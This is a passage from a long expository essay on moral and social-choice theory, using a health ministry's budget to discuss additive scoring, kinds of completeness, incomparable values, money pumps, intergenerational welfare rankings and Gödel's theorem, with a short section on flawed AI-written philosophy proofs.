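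|---|---|---|---|
| Small benefit | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium benefit | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Large benefit | 5 | 7 | 9 |

No system that adds points for benefit and severity can reproduce the official's ranking, even though a larger benefit or a worse illness always improves a programme's position. A small benefit for a serious illness ranks above a medium benefit for a mild one, so going from mild to serious must add more points than going from small to medium. A medium benefit for a severe illness also ranks above a large benefit for a serious one, so going from serious to severe must add more points than going from medium to large. Together, these imply that a small benefit for a severe illness should rank above a large benefit for a mild one, but the official ranks them the other way round.

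The official has violated a condition called double cancellation, which every additive scoring system satisfies. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026) checks a counterexample with three criteria in which the order of the levels on each criterion never depends on the other criteria, but double cancellation still fails. Anyone who wants to add up points therefore has to defend double cancellation separately, or test it by asking officials about combinations like those in the table.

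The paper's broader headline claim is that double cancellation does not follow from a longer list of axioms about the order of options. The model offered as proof cannot show this, because it has additive scores, and another theorem in the paper proves that additive scores guarantee double cancellation. The model instead lacks a scale that can be divided ever more finely. Lean did expose a different mistake during the project, when a condition Li and colleagues had written turned out to be too strong even for a simple additive example.

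A program can also find ways to resolve a conflict between principles. *An Auditable Possibility Atlas for Social Choice* (2026) covers a case based on Amartya Sen's work, with two people and four options, and records which combinations of conditions can hold together. For each consistent combination, a solver finds a rule that satisfies it, and a separate program checks the rule. For some inconsistent combinations, Lean rechecks the solver's proof of inconsistency. The atlas also identifies a set of conditions that conflict only when all of them are present, and a small set to remove to restore consistency. This gives a committee a list of possible repairs, but only for this small case.

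### Proofs written by AI

*Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing*, a 2026 forum post, reports a trial in which the AI model Claude wrote proofs in moral philosophy. One proof extended Arrhenius's impossibility result to people who are uncertain which moral theory is true. A critic thought the proofs were bad and this extension was obvious. A single ranking of populations that someone reaches by weighing several theories is already subject to the original theorem. The proof also introduced an "agreement" axiom that it never used, as Claude eventually conceded in its commentary.

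A second proof used an axiom about populations that differ by no more than "some fixed bounded amount", a phrase the axiom followed with examples. The critic objected that any two populations differ by some bounded amount, and that a formal axiom should not contain an "e.g." Writing the proof in Lean would have required Claude to make that axiom precise. Lean can also flag assumptions that a proof never uses, but it would not have shown that the first result was too obvious to be interesting.

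The critic found the failures surprising given how good AI has become at mathematics. One suggested explanation is that philosophy is harder to train for because answers usually can't be checked automatically. The post's author still expects AI to become useful for writing formal proofs in philosophy, but worries that training it to be better at philosophy could make it more persuasive when it is wrong. The trial is weak evidence about what AI can do with a proof assistant, because it was small and the critic suspected that the model had not used extended reasoning.

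### Which premise to give up

Even a perfect proof leaves people to choose which premise to reject. Faced with Arrhenius's second theorem, a total utilitarian accepts the repugnant conclusion, someone who ranks populations by average welfare rejects dominance addition, and someone who ranks one life like Haydn's above any number of oyster lives rejects inequality aversion. Temkin rejects transitivity. Sakamoto notes that Zuber and others argued in 2021 that avoiding the repugnant conclusion should not be the main goal of population ethics.

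The theorem limits how confident anyone can be in all the premises together. The theorem's three conditions, transitivity, and the denial of the repugnant conclusion cannot all be true. Since at least one must be false, the chances that each is false must add up to at least 100%. For someone who is 95% sure of each of the five claims, those chances add up to only 25%, so they need to lower their confidence across the five by a total of at least 75 percentage points.

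Suppose an official is 99% sure of egalitarian dominance, 95% sure of transitivity, 85% sure of dominance addition and 80% sure of inequality aversion. The official's doubts about these four principles add up to 41 percentage points. The official must then be at least 59% confident in the repugnant conclusion, or become less sure of at least one of the principles.

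## Deciding what kind of completeness to require

An official who gives up a principle to escape a contradiction may leave some cases undecided. Someone who gives up every principle has a perfectly consistent framework that decides nothing. Consistency is therefore not enough, and people who test frameworks usually ask for completeness as well. But they use that word for at least four properties:

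- Ranking completeness: for any two options, at least one ranks at least as good as the other.
- Verdict completeness: every option in every choice receives a verdict, given all the empirical facts.
- Coverage of considerations: everything that matters morally has a place somewhere in the framework.
- Deductive completeness: for every sentence of a formal language, the axioms prove either it or its negation.

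### Having one kind and lacking another

Suppose that only three things matter in the health budget: healthy years, how badly off the patients are, and the ministry's promises.

| Framework | Ranks every pair? | Gives every option a verdict? | Covers everything that matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank programmes by total healthy years | Yes | No | No |
| Permit any programme that breaks no promise and forbid the rest | No | Yes | No |
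| Treat all three as reasons, with no weights | No | No | Yes |
| Add up all three with fixed weights and fund the highest total | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ranking by healthy years still needs a rule to turn it into verdicts. The rule about promises forbids C and permits A and B, but doesn't determine which of the two is better. The weighted sum passes all three tests but could still be badly wrong, for example if it gave one broken promise the weight of ten thousand lives.

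Missing considerations are the hardest gaps to notice. If a ranking doesn't compare two programmes, officials find out as soon as they ask about that pair. But a framework that only adds up healthy years gives every programme a total, even one that tests drugs on prisoners without their consent, and nothing in the total shows that consent was ignored.

A set of axioms is deductively complete if it proves or refutes every sentence in its formal language, which doesn't require a complete ranking. For example, a language might only be able to name two programmes, A and B, and compare them. The axioms could be that A and B are different, that there are no other programmes, that each is at least as good as itself, and that neither is at least as good as the other. These axioms are deductively complete even though they leave A and B unranked. They refute the sentence "some programme is at least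 as good as every programme", for instance.

The reverse also happens. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require a complete ranking of lotteries, but you can't use them to prove or disprove that 40 healthy years for certain are better than a coin toss between 20 and 60, because that depends on the person.

### The case for requiring an answer every time

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended utilitarianism in *The Methods of Ethics*. Critics often dismiss his defence because it seems to rely on a power of reason to grasp moral truths directly. McKeever (2001), in *Completeness as an Ideal for Moral Theory*, argues that this misreads Sidgwick and that the important premise is the Completeness Assumption, which few people have examined. The assumption requires verdict completeness: an ideally acceptable moral theory must enable us, in principle, to determine whether any act is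 right, given all the empirical facts. McKeever thinks that plausible views about the nature of morality support the assumption, and that recent attempts to reject it fail.

Rawls had a more practical complaint about the theories he called intuitionist, which list several principles without weighing them. He argued that if nobody can give ethical reasons for the weights, rational discussion ends, so such a theory is "but half a conception" of justice. Suppose two officials both accept that total benefit matters and that the worse off matter more, but one funds C and the other funds B. Neither official has misapplied the principles or can use them to persuade the other.

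A complete ranking alone would not answer Rawls's complaint. If the ministry chose its weights at random, it could rank every programme, but it still would not have given the official who lost the argument a reason.

McKeever defends Sidgwick's assumption but concludes that Sidgwick's argument for utilitarianism fails, because satisfying the assumption is no reason to accept a theory. Even the rule "take whichever option comes first in the alphabet" can give a verdict in every choice. Egoism, the view that each person should pursue their own greatest good, is a more serious example from Sidgwick's own book. It is as complete as utilitarianism, so completeness could not help him choose between them. He found no principled way to choose, and admitted "an ultimate and fundamental contradiction" in practical reason.

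The assumption also concerns a theory in its ideal, finished form. A theorist can fill gaps later, so a gap today is weak evidence against the theory's existing principles. Timmerman and Cohen (2020), in *The Limits of Virtue Ethics*, view completeness more favourably. They count it as an asset because a complete theory explains more, though they accept that an incomplete one may be better overall. The two positions are compatible if completeness makes a true theory more valuable without making any theory more likely to be true.

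### Sayre-McCord's argument

Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, goes further and treats the completeness of a theory as a warning sign. He calls a theory coherent if it meets three requirements:

- Consistency: its principles never give conflicting directions.
- Connectedness: a path of justification links each principle to all the others.
- Completeness: it provides an answer to every moral question that it recognises as legitimate.

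Utilitarianism meets all three easily, because its one basic principle resolves every conflict, justifies every lesser rule and answers every question. A theory with two basic principles has more trouble. If "favour the larger total" and "favour the worse off" can conflict, the theory needs a priority rule. That rule violates connectedness if it has no justification, and if it justifies both principles, it becomes the theory's only basic principle. Even a theory with one principle can fail, because an absolute duty to keep promises can conflict with itself, as in the case of the ministry's promises to two towns.

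Sayre-McCord accepts coherence as an ideal. He objects to requiring it of working theories, the ones people use to guide their actions, as he thinks Rawls and Ronald Dworkin do. His argument assumes that the fully correct theory is coherent, and adds two premises:

1. Any moral theory we develop will fall short of the fully correct one.
2. Any two different coherent theories that cover the same ground are incompatible.

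It follows that any coherent theory we develop is incompatible with the correct one. Suppose the correct ranking of the programmes is B, A, C. Each of the other five strict orderings gets at least one pair wrong. An official who claims only that B is better than A, and leaves C unranked, has made no mistake.

The argument is valid and its premises are plausible, but its conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a theory that is wrong about only one strange case in a million is still incompatible with the correct theory. Sayre-McCord also counts two theories as different if they give different reasons for the same verdicts, so a formula could pick the right programme every year and still be "wrong" in his sense.

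Leaving gaps in a framework can also lead to mistakes, because somebody still has to make the decisions it doesn't settle. Suppose a partial framework settles 70 of a ministry's 100 decisions and gets 95% of them right. A complete version also settles the other 30, but gets only 60% of those right, so it makes 15.5 mistakes on average. If officials decide those 30 cases themselves and get 70% right, the average total falls to 12.5. If they get only half right, it rises to 18.5. Sayre-McCord's argument doesn't establish which is more likely. Leaving gaps makes it possible for a framework to avoid every error, but even this partial framework makes 3.5 mistakes on average, so it is almost certainly incompatible with the correct theory too.

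The argument is stronger against becoming too attached to a complete theory. Under the coherence requirement, people would have to keep the best coherent theory they have until a better one arrives, even when its results look wrong. Sayre-McCord compares this with physics. When physicists had evidence for both the wave and particle theories of light, they would have had to embrace one and defend it against the evidence for the other. The sensible alternative was to limit the claims of both until they no longer conflicted.

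A ministry can avoid this problem by following a complete formula without believing all its verdicts. In the same way, a court can enforce a six-year limit on claims without thinking that a claim loses its moral force when the six years are up.

Dworkin defends the requirement partly because it protects against officials who pass off prejudice or self-interest as moral insight. Sayre-McCord replies that consistency already forces people to give reasons, and that a devious official can disguise an abuse as a change of mind under either requirement. He is right, but unweighted principles make the disguise much easier. An official could favor a friend's clinic by citing need if it treats the very ill, or total benefit if it treats thousands, without contradicting any stated principle. With a published formula, the official would have to change the weights publicly to do this.

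### Right, wrong and neither

Moore (2007) argues in *Ethical Theory, Completeness & Consistency* that many well-known theories don't meet even modest standards of completeness. He says many leading theories fail to account for both right and wrong, and some are inconsistent because they allow an act to be both.

A theory with two rules can be both incomplete and inconsistent. Suppose its rules are that keeping a promise is right and injuring someone is wrong. The theory gives no verdict on a walk in the park, and two conflicting verdicts on keeping a promise to beat somebody up. Defining "wrong" as "not right" would fill the gap, but only by making the walk wrong.

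Timmerman and Cohen set a higher standard. They require a complete theory to give precise conditions for the moral status of everything that it says has one, and to identify the most basic features that explain that status. An exact principle that sorted every possible act correctly would still be incomplete if it didn't explain why the right acts were right. But a theory can be complete even if some moral questions have no answer, provided it identifies which acts have an indeterminate status.

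Few ethical theories pass a test for completeness. Timmerman and Cohen think W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties is probably about as incomplete as existing versions of virtue ethics. They add that many single-principle theories are also incomplete, partly because they don't specify whether actualism or possibilism is correct.

Suppose an official can either fund programme A, which would gain 50 healthy years, or start a new programme, which would gain 70 if the official saw it through and 10 if not. The official could see it through but knows that they would lose interest. A possibilist would recommend the new programme, because 70 is the best result within the official's power. An actualist would recommend A, because the new programme would in fact gain only 10. The rule "fund whatever gains the most healthy years" doesn't determine which programme to choose until someone decides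 whether "start it and see it through" counts as an option.

### The dispute over virtue ethics

Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, faces the charge of incompleteness more often than most theories. Timmerman and Cohen argue that its existing versions can do very little to answer hard questions, such as how much people in rich countries must sacrifice for those in extreme poverty. A utilitarian who knew all the facts could in principle work out the amount, whereas an answer like "as much as a generous person would" doesn't specify it.

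Robert Johnson objected in 2003 that virtue ethics seems to leave out some duties altogether. Virtue ethicists often hold that an act is right if and only if a fully virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. Suppose a habitual liar keeps a list of their lies in order to become more honest. A completely honest person would have no reason to keep such a list, so the criterion cannot explain why the liar should. McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, compares a theory with this gap to a system of logic that cannot prove every logical truth.

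Strictly speaking, the criterion does imply that keeping the list is not right, because a virtuous person wouldn't keep one. Johnson's case therefore shows that the criterion can give an answer and still fail to account for a duty. Only someone who already believes in the duty can see this kind of gap.

Valerie Tiberius replied that an act is right if it accords with the reasons that would guide a virtuous person. The liar and the honest person could then do different things out of the same concern for good character. McAleer objects by citing the television series *Dexter*, in which a serial killer and his police detective step-sister share commitments to justice and a safer city. Reasons this broad provide little guidance if the same one can lead to both murder and arrest.

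Each of McAleer's own solutions recovers the duty to try to improve, but each has a drawback. One defines wrong acts as those a fully vicious person would characteristically do. A vicious person wouldn't try to improve, so failing to try is wrong. But a careful liar might also list his lies to keep his story straight, so whether keeping the list is wrong depends on how one describes it.

Another solution keeps the original criterion and adds a category of acts that are wrong but good to do. McAleer's example is a smoker who cuts down from two packs a day to half a pack. This category helps explain why people praise partial progress, but it would be awkward in a framework that issues verdicts. If people sometimes ought to do what the framework forbids, they need another rule for when to ignore its verdict.

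McAleer also draws on the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, for whom righteousness includes doing what suits the situation. Since a person's moral development is part of the situation, the list can be right for the liar and unnecessary for the honest person. McAleer acknowledges that critics may find this too vague to guide action, but replies that this is a different objection from Johnson's. The vagueness objection is very close to Timmerman and Cohen's, however, since they require precise conditions.

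Under the remaining solution, an act is right if it respects, expresses or promotes virtue. Keeping the list promotes honesty, so it counts as right. This seems the most direct repair, although a framework using it would still need a rule for acts that promote one virtue and violate another.

Some virtue ethicists would reject any test of completeness. In *Competitive Virtue Ethics and Narrow Morality*, Cokelet describes a "radical" camp that follows Elizabeth Anscombe in giving up the concepts of moral obligation and permissibility. Their theories aren't meant to include verdicts on which acts are obligatory or permissible, so the lack of such verdicts isn't a fault, but anyone who needs those verdicts will have to use a different framework.

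### Baumann's completeness condition

In 1959 Richard Brandt described ethical theory as a search for principles from which all true ethical statements follow, given enough facts. Baumann discusses this standard, now known as the completeness condition, in *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*. A theory should entail the correct verdict in every case that has one, though some cases may have none. Baumann treats the condition as an ideal, because some philosophers deliberately cover less. Thomas Scanlon, for example, limits his theory to what people owe each other.

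Unlike verdict completeness, Baumann's condition allows a theory to be silent where there is nothing to get right, but it adds the much stronger requirement that the theory's verdicts be correct. The alphabet rule can be verdict-complete and still fail Baumann's condition. Nobody can confirm that a theory meets the condition without already knowing the correct verdicts, so it is more useful as a goal than as a test.

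New cases are a partial check on completeness. Baumann points out that a theory built by copying another theory's verdicts may give no verdict on a situation nobody has considered, such as how to treat a conscious artificial intelligence. A theory built on the features behind those verdicts can extend to the new case. A ministry that keeps only a record of its past decisions has the same problem when someone proposes a kind of treatment it has never funded.

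The condition also makes moral theories more vulnerable to scepticism. In *Skeptical Repercussions*, another chapter of the same book, Baumann compares them with scientific theories, which typically cover a single field. An equally believable rival to one theory in biology would leave the rest of science unaffected. But a moral theory is supposed to cover nearly all of morality, so one equally believable rival with the same verdicts could undermine confidence in its account of why acts are right.

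### Which kind to require

A public allocation formula should rank every pair of programmes that it may have to compare, and come with a rule for turning the ranking into decisions. Applicants need an answer, and any gap leaves the decision to the preferences of whichever official handles the case. Kraus makes a similar demand of the law in *Legal Determinacy and Moral Justification*, arguing that moral reasons justify an area of law only if they fully determine the results of its cases, though the reasoning can be inconclusive and may later prove mistaken.

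Sayre-McCord concedes that a simple coherent theory may be the best basis for political cooperation among people who disagree about morality, and that his first premise may not apply to a theory with a very limited scope. A health formula can have a limited scope because it never has to compare a hip replacement with the survival of humanity.

The formula will still leave out things that matter. The ministry should publish a list of the omissions it knows about and let applicants appeal on those grounds. To keep appeals from becoming a way around the formula, officials should give written reasons for each exception and apply the same reasons to similar cases later.

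It is more important for a personal guide to cover the relevant considerations than to rank the options. Suppose someone is deciding whether to leave a good job to look after a parent. A guide that scored only income and health would give a clear answer, but it could stop the person from thinking about loyalty or regret. A list that included loyalty and regret without weights would leave the choice open, but the person knows the details and can take more time to decide. The guide should also be consistent. People are good at finding reasons for what they already want to do, so it would help to keep a record of how they weighed the same considerations before.

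A philosophical theory should aim to meet Baumann's condition and to give the explanations that Timmerman and Cohen ask for, since its purpose is to find out what is right and why. It is reasonable to judge a finished theory by that standard, but not to reject an unfinished one because it has gaps or to accept a theory only because it has none. If a theorist thinks a case has no answer, the theory should explain why, so that readers can tell it from a case nobody has worked out.

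None of the three needs deductive completeness. A formula can rank any two programmes by arithmetic, even though Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list settles every sentence of arithmetic. Requiring deductive completeness makes sense only for a small formal model, such as the language with two programmes, where someone wants to be sure that the axioms settle every question.

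## Finding the cases the framework cannot rank

A ministry that wants its framework to rank every pair of programmes can test it by listing the pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n programmes, so 20 programmes make 190. For each pair, officials record whether the framework ranks one programme higher, ranks them equally or leaves them unranked. The share of ranked pairs depends heavily on which pairs are listed. Almost any framework will rank a useful programme above a useless one, so the list should come from real applications and include pairs that are hard to rank.

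Officials then look for the cause of each gap, because different causes need different remedies.

| Cause of the gap | How to recognise it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Each possible value of the missing fact gives a ranking, but the rankings differ | Evidence |
| Imprecise weights | Each acceptable weight gives a ranking, but the rankings differ | A narrower range of weights |
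| Incomparable values | No weight is the correct one | A rule for choosing without a ranking |
| Infinite quantities | The totals are infinite or have no definite value | A time limit, or a rule for comparing infinite series |
| Impossible computation | The framework implies an answer that nobody can calculate | An approximation, or a simpler rule |

If officials know only that programme C adds between 25 and 40 healthy days per person, for example, A ranks higher if the true figure is near 25 and C ranks higher if it is near 40, so the pair stays unranked until a better trial narrows the estimate. Drapeau and Jamneshan (2018), in *Conditional Preference Orders and their Numerical Representations*, model such gaps. In their example, someone can't choose between a walk and a museum for a Sunday a month away, but would prefer the walk if the day were warm and sunny. They assume that for any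 two options, some piece of information would settle the choice. That is plausible for weather and drug trials, but officials could know everything about the patients in A and B and still disagree about how much extra weight to give the worse off.

### Ranking by agreement

In the earlier calculations, each person's score was x^a, where x is their lifetime healthy years and a is 1 for the plain sum or 0.5 for the sum of square roots. As a rises from 0.5 to 1, the order of each pair reverses once.

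| Pair | Ahead at low powers | Ahead at high powers | Where the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | A | About 0.62 |
| A and C | A | C | About 0.57 |
| B and C | B | C | Just under 0.60 |

If the ministry settles on one power, such as 1, it can rank all three pairs. If officials can't agree on a power, the ministry can rank a pair only when every power they accept gives the same order. If they accept powers from 0.6 to 1, C beats both A and B, but the ministry can't rank A against B. If they accept powers from 0.5 to 1, it can't rank any pair.

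Officials can also use the test to find where more discussion would help. Raising the lower limit from 0.6 to 0.62 would put A above B and complete the ranking, but lowering the upper limit from 1 to 0.9 would not change the ranking.

The ministry has to use the same power for both programmes in each comparison. As the power goes from 0.6 to 1, A's score runs from 6.15 to 50 and C's from 6.24 to 60. An official who compared only these ranges would see a large overlap and miss that C scores higher than A at every power.

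In general, a framework can represent an incomplete ranking with a set U of utility functions:

x ≿ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

This ranking is always transitive, because each function's ranking is. Adding functions to the set can only remove comparisons. Two options are equally good only if every function ranks them equally, and they are unranked if some functions rank one higher and others rank the other higher.

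A version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers incomplete rankings. If preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, but not completeness, they can be represented by a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. Drapeau and Jamneshan trace such representations to Bewley and to Dubra and Ok. McCarthy and colleagues' results on aggregation without completeness extend the idea from one person to a society.

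### The small-improvement argument

Imprecise weights might only mean that officials haven't finished thinking. Many philosophers believe that some gaps would remain even after they had, mainly because of the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this argument with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

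1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the legal career without it.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, the improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. So they are not equally good.

Programmes A and B behave in the same way when the ministry accepts powers from 0.5 to 1. Let A* be a version of A that gives each patient 5.1 extra years instead of 5. A* beats A at every power, so if A and B were tied, A* would beat B at every power too. It beats B at a power of 1, by 51 to 40, but loses at 0.5, by 3.52 to 3.70, so A and B are not tied.

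A larger improvement, such as treating 11 patients instead of ten, would raise A's scores to 55 and 3.80 and put it ahead of B throughout the range. A's benefits need to grow by only about 7% to beat B at every power, whereas B's would have to grow by 25% to beat A. The test could report these figures for every gap, since a pair that needs a 7% improvement is much closer to being ranked than one that needs a tenfold improvement.

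The argument does not prove that there is no correct ranking. One objection is that the careers do have an exact order, but people know too little to find it. If so, the third premise amounts only to the claim that nobody can tell whether the improved legal career is better. Another objection is that ordinary language requires one of any two things to be at least as good as the other. Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better".

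### Parity and vagueness

Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but argues that they can still be compared. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she challenges the assumption that two things can compare only as "better", "worse" or "equally good", and proposes a fourth possibility, that they are "on a par".

Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. She describes a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly worse than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor because he is clearly more creative. Chang thinks that a small difference in creativity cannot make two comparable people incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with every earlier sculptor, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that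 this argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable". Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap either, but it doesn't follow that a million grains are not a heap.

John Broome thinks the supposed gaps in the ranking are cases of vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs would not resolve, and "better" may have them too. On this view, A is better than B, worse than B, or equally good, but it is indeterminate which.

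The argument uses versions of A that help one patient, two patients, three and so on. B is better than the smallest versions and worse than the largest. Suppose there is a zone between these where neither programme is better. Its upper edge should be vague, because it is hard to believe that exactly the 11th patient makes the difference. For a version at that edge, it is false that B is better and not false that the version of A is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that any such version of A is better. That leaves no borderline cases, so the edge must be sharp. Broome would rather reject the zone than accept a sharp edge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the collapsing principle and advises caution about the conclusion.

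Wlodek Rabinowicz offers a simpler account of parity. One option is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. This fits the ministry's set of utility functions well, with each function representing a permissible preference. But the same set could also represent the possible values of an unknown weight, or the ways of making a vague weight precise. The unranked pairs would be the same on all three readings, so the test cannot show which is right. The reading still matters, because officials should try to find the weight if it is unknown, may reasonably stipulate it if it is vague, and may simply choose one if several are permissible.

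### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person who makes it, that leaves them worse off than when they started. Some philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

Suppose the ministry accepts powers from 0.5 to 1 and plans to fund A*. An official proposes B instead. The ministry hasn't ranked A* above B, so it allows the change. Another official then proposes the original A, which the ministry hasn't ranked below B, and it allows this change too. The ministry ends up with A, and ten patients have each lost a tenth of a healthy year with no benefit in return. With a complete, transitive ranking, the ministry could not allow both changes, because B would have to be at least as good as A*, and A at least as good as B. A would then have to be at least as good as A*, even though it is worse for ten patients.

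Nothing forced the ministry to make either change, but a policy that permits a pure loss still looks defective. A stronger reply is to keep a record of rejected options and never accept anything worse than one of them. The ministry would then have to refuse A, because it had already given up A*.

Defenders of completeness object that the choice between A and B would then depend on a past decision that makes no difference to any patient. A new official who had never heard of A* could choose A, but one who knew its history could not. That is odd in a theory of what is best, but less of a problem for a public body, which already has to keep records and honour its commitments. The money pump is a good reason for the ministry to plan its decisions as a series, but not a reason to think that either A or B is better than the other. Picking a power of 0.7 just to avoid the pump would claim a precision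 that the officials don't have.

### Choosing without a full ranking

The ministry can still adopt a rule for deciding between unranked programmes. When it accepts powers from 0.5 to 1, three plausible rules give different results.

| Rule | Programmes it permits |
|---|---|
| Permit any programme unless another beats it at every power | A, B and C |
| Permit any programme that comes first at some power | B and C |
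| Choose the programme with the best guaranteed share of the top score | C |

Under the first rule, A is permissible because B beats it only at low powers and C only at high ones. The second rule excludes A because B ranks first at powers up to about 0.60 and C ranks first above that. An official who sees A as a sensible compromise will prefer the first rule, while one who thinks a single unknown power is correct has reason to prefer the second.

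The third rule compares each programme's score with the best available score at the same power. C always gets at least 90% of the best score, while A can fall to 83% and B to 67%. The rule limits how far wrong the ministry can be and always produces a choice, but it treats a given percentage loss as equally serious at every power, which is another moral assumption. A lottery between the permitted programmes avoids that assumption and gives each group of patients a chance.

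Vague rules need a different treatment. Suppose the ministry has a recording of everything it told the patients' group, and the words are a borderline case of a promise not to fund C. More evidence would not settle whether the ministry made that promise. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams discusses a voter in the same position, who knows exactly what they said to a candidate but not whether it amounted to a promise.

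According to one theory of vagueness, "promise" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. If so, the ministry could treat whether C breaks a promise as an ordinary uncertainty and give each answer a probability of 50%. With a penalty of 15 healthy years for a broken promise, C would score 60 − 7.5, or 52.5, and beat A's 50. If the uncertainty is instead about morality itself, Williams thinks the ministry should not average over it. C's score is then either 45 or 60, and the ministry can't know which. Williams leans towards treating the uncertainty as ordinary if the sharp-boundary theory is right, but finds no compelling argument either way.

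### Infinitely many generations

Totals can fail to rank policies that affect an endless series of generations. If every generation has 50 healthy years per person under one policy and 60 under another, both totals are infinite, although the second policy is plainly better. Economists call a series of values like this, one for each generation, a utility stream.

Discounting makes the totals finite by giving later benefits less weight. At 3% a year, a healthy year a century from now counts about a nineteenth as much as one today. Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928, as Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) recount in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*. Those who agree with Ramsey usually want a ranking that meets two conditions:

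- Anonymity: swapping the wellbeing of any two generations makes no difference.
- Strong Pareto: if no generation is worse off and at least one is better off, the stream is better.

The overtaking rule satisfies both. It ranks stream x above stream y if the running total of x's lead eventually stays above some positive number. But it cannot rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because the running total of the first stream's lead alternates forever between 1 and 0.

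In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete ranking meeting both conditions exists. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) outlines the proof. The proof first ranks x above y if reordering finitely many of x's generations makes x at least as good as y for every generation and better for at least one. This leaves many pairs unranked, so the proof then uses a general theorem to extend the partial ranking to a complete one. That theorem relies on the axiom of choice, under which one can select an item from each of infinitely many sets, even without a rule for selecting them. Svensson's proof therefore gives no way to find out how the complete ranking orders a difficult pair.

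Zame and Luc Lauwers independently showed that no better proof is possible. Even if the Pareto condition applies only when every generation is better off, any such ranking implies the existence of a set that nobody can explicitly describe. In Zame's proof, the set is so irregular that it has no well-defined size. Nobody can prove or refute that the ranking exists using just the axioms behind almost all of economics, which include only a weaker form of the axiom of choice.

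Zame also claimed that any ranking that treats generations equally must leave almost all pairs of streams without a strict order. Greinecker and Nielsen disprove this in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*. They prove that a complete ranking exists that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto and puts almost every pair in strict order, although nobody could use it. The mistake does not affect Zame's other theorems.

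A ranking can be usable without having a numerical score. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2021) gives the example of lexicographic order, which is easy to describe but has no utility function. The better of two streams is the one with higher wellbeing in the first generation where they differ. That ranking violates anonymity, however. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score can satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto, even if each generation has only two possible levels of wellbeing.

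Dubey and Laguzzi (October 2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, study a weaker condition. "Almost weak Pareto" applies only when no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. They prove that a score satisfying this condition and anonymity exists exactly when the possible levels of wellbeing contain no subset ordered like the integers, which run on forever in both directions. The levels 1, 2, 3, … pass this test. The fractions between 0 and 1 fail it because they include …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …. When the levels fail, nobody can explicitly describe even a complete ranking that meets both conditions.

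A ministry that measured lifetimes in whole days would pass. For levels such as 1, 2, 3, …, Dubey and Laguzzi construct a score that first counts the generations at the lowest level, with fewer being better. If the counts are equal, it compares the counts at the next level, continuing up to a level that infinitely many generations share.

This score has serious drawbacks. It ranks a stream in which every generation is at level 2 above one in which the first generation is at level 1 and all others are at level 100. It also ranks a stream in which everyone is at level 1 equal to one in which every second generation rises to level 2. Almost weak Pareto allows this tie because infinitely many generations gain nothing. The ministry could avoid infinite streams by counting only a fixed number of generations, but then its ranking might depend on how many it counted.

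### When Gödel's theorem applies

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about what a set of axioms can prove. *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) describes the proof. It assigns a code to every symbol, so each formula and each proof can be written as a single number. For example, if "0" has code 6 and "=" has code 5, "0 = 0" becomes 2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶, or 243,000,000. Statements about numbers can then serve as statements about proofs, and Gödel used this to construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has no proof". If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that sentence, and under a slightly stronger assumption they cannot refute it either.

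The theorem applies to an ethical theory if the theory meets these conditions:

- It is a set of axioms in a formal language, and a computer could list the axioms.
- It can express and prove enough about the addition and multiplication of whole numbers.
- It is consistent.

A formal theory of populations of every possible size could easily meet all three. Some sentence in its language would then have no proof or refutation, but that sentence might be purely about numbers, and the theory could still rank every pair of populations.

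Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't apply to a list of informal principles, to a language that can only name and compare two programmes, or to some theories that use numbers. Alfred Tarski proved that the standard axioms for adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers are enough to prove or disprove every sentence in their language. Gödel's construction doesn't work there because the language cannot pick out the whole numbers from among the reals. A framework that needs only weighted sums for a fixed list of people can therefore be deductively complete.

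Looser uses of the theorem often build the conclusion into their definitions. Baek (2018), in *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, defines a good action as "an arbitrary Turing machine", that is, any computer program. Baek then cites Rice's theorem, a relative of Gödel's, to conclude that nobody can determine whether an action is good. But Rice's theorem shows only that no single method works for all programs, and it is often easy to tell what a particular program does. People who don't already accept the definition also have no reason to accept the conclusion.

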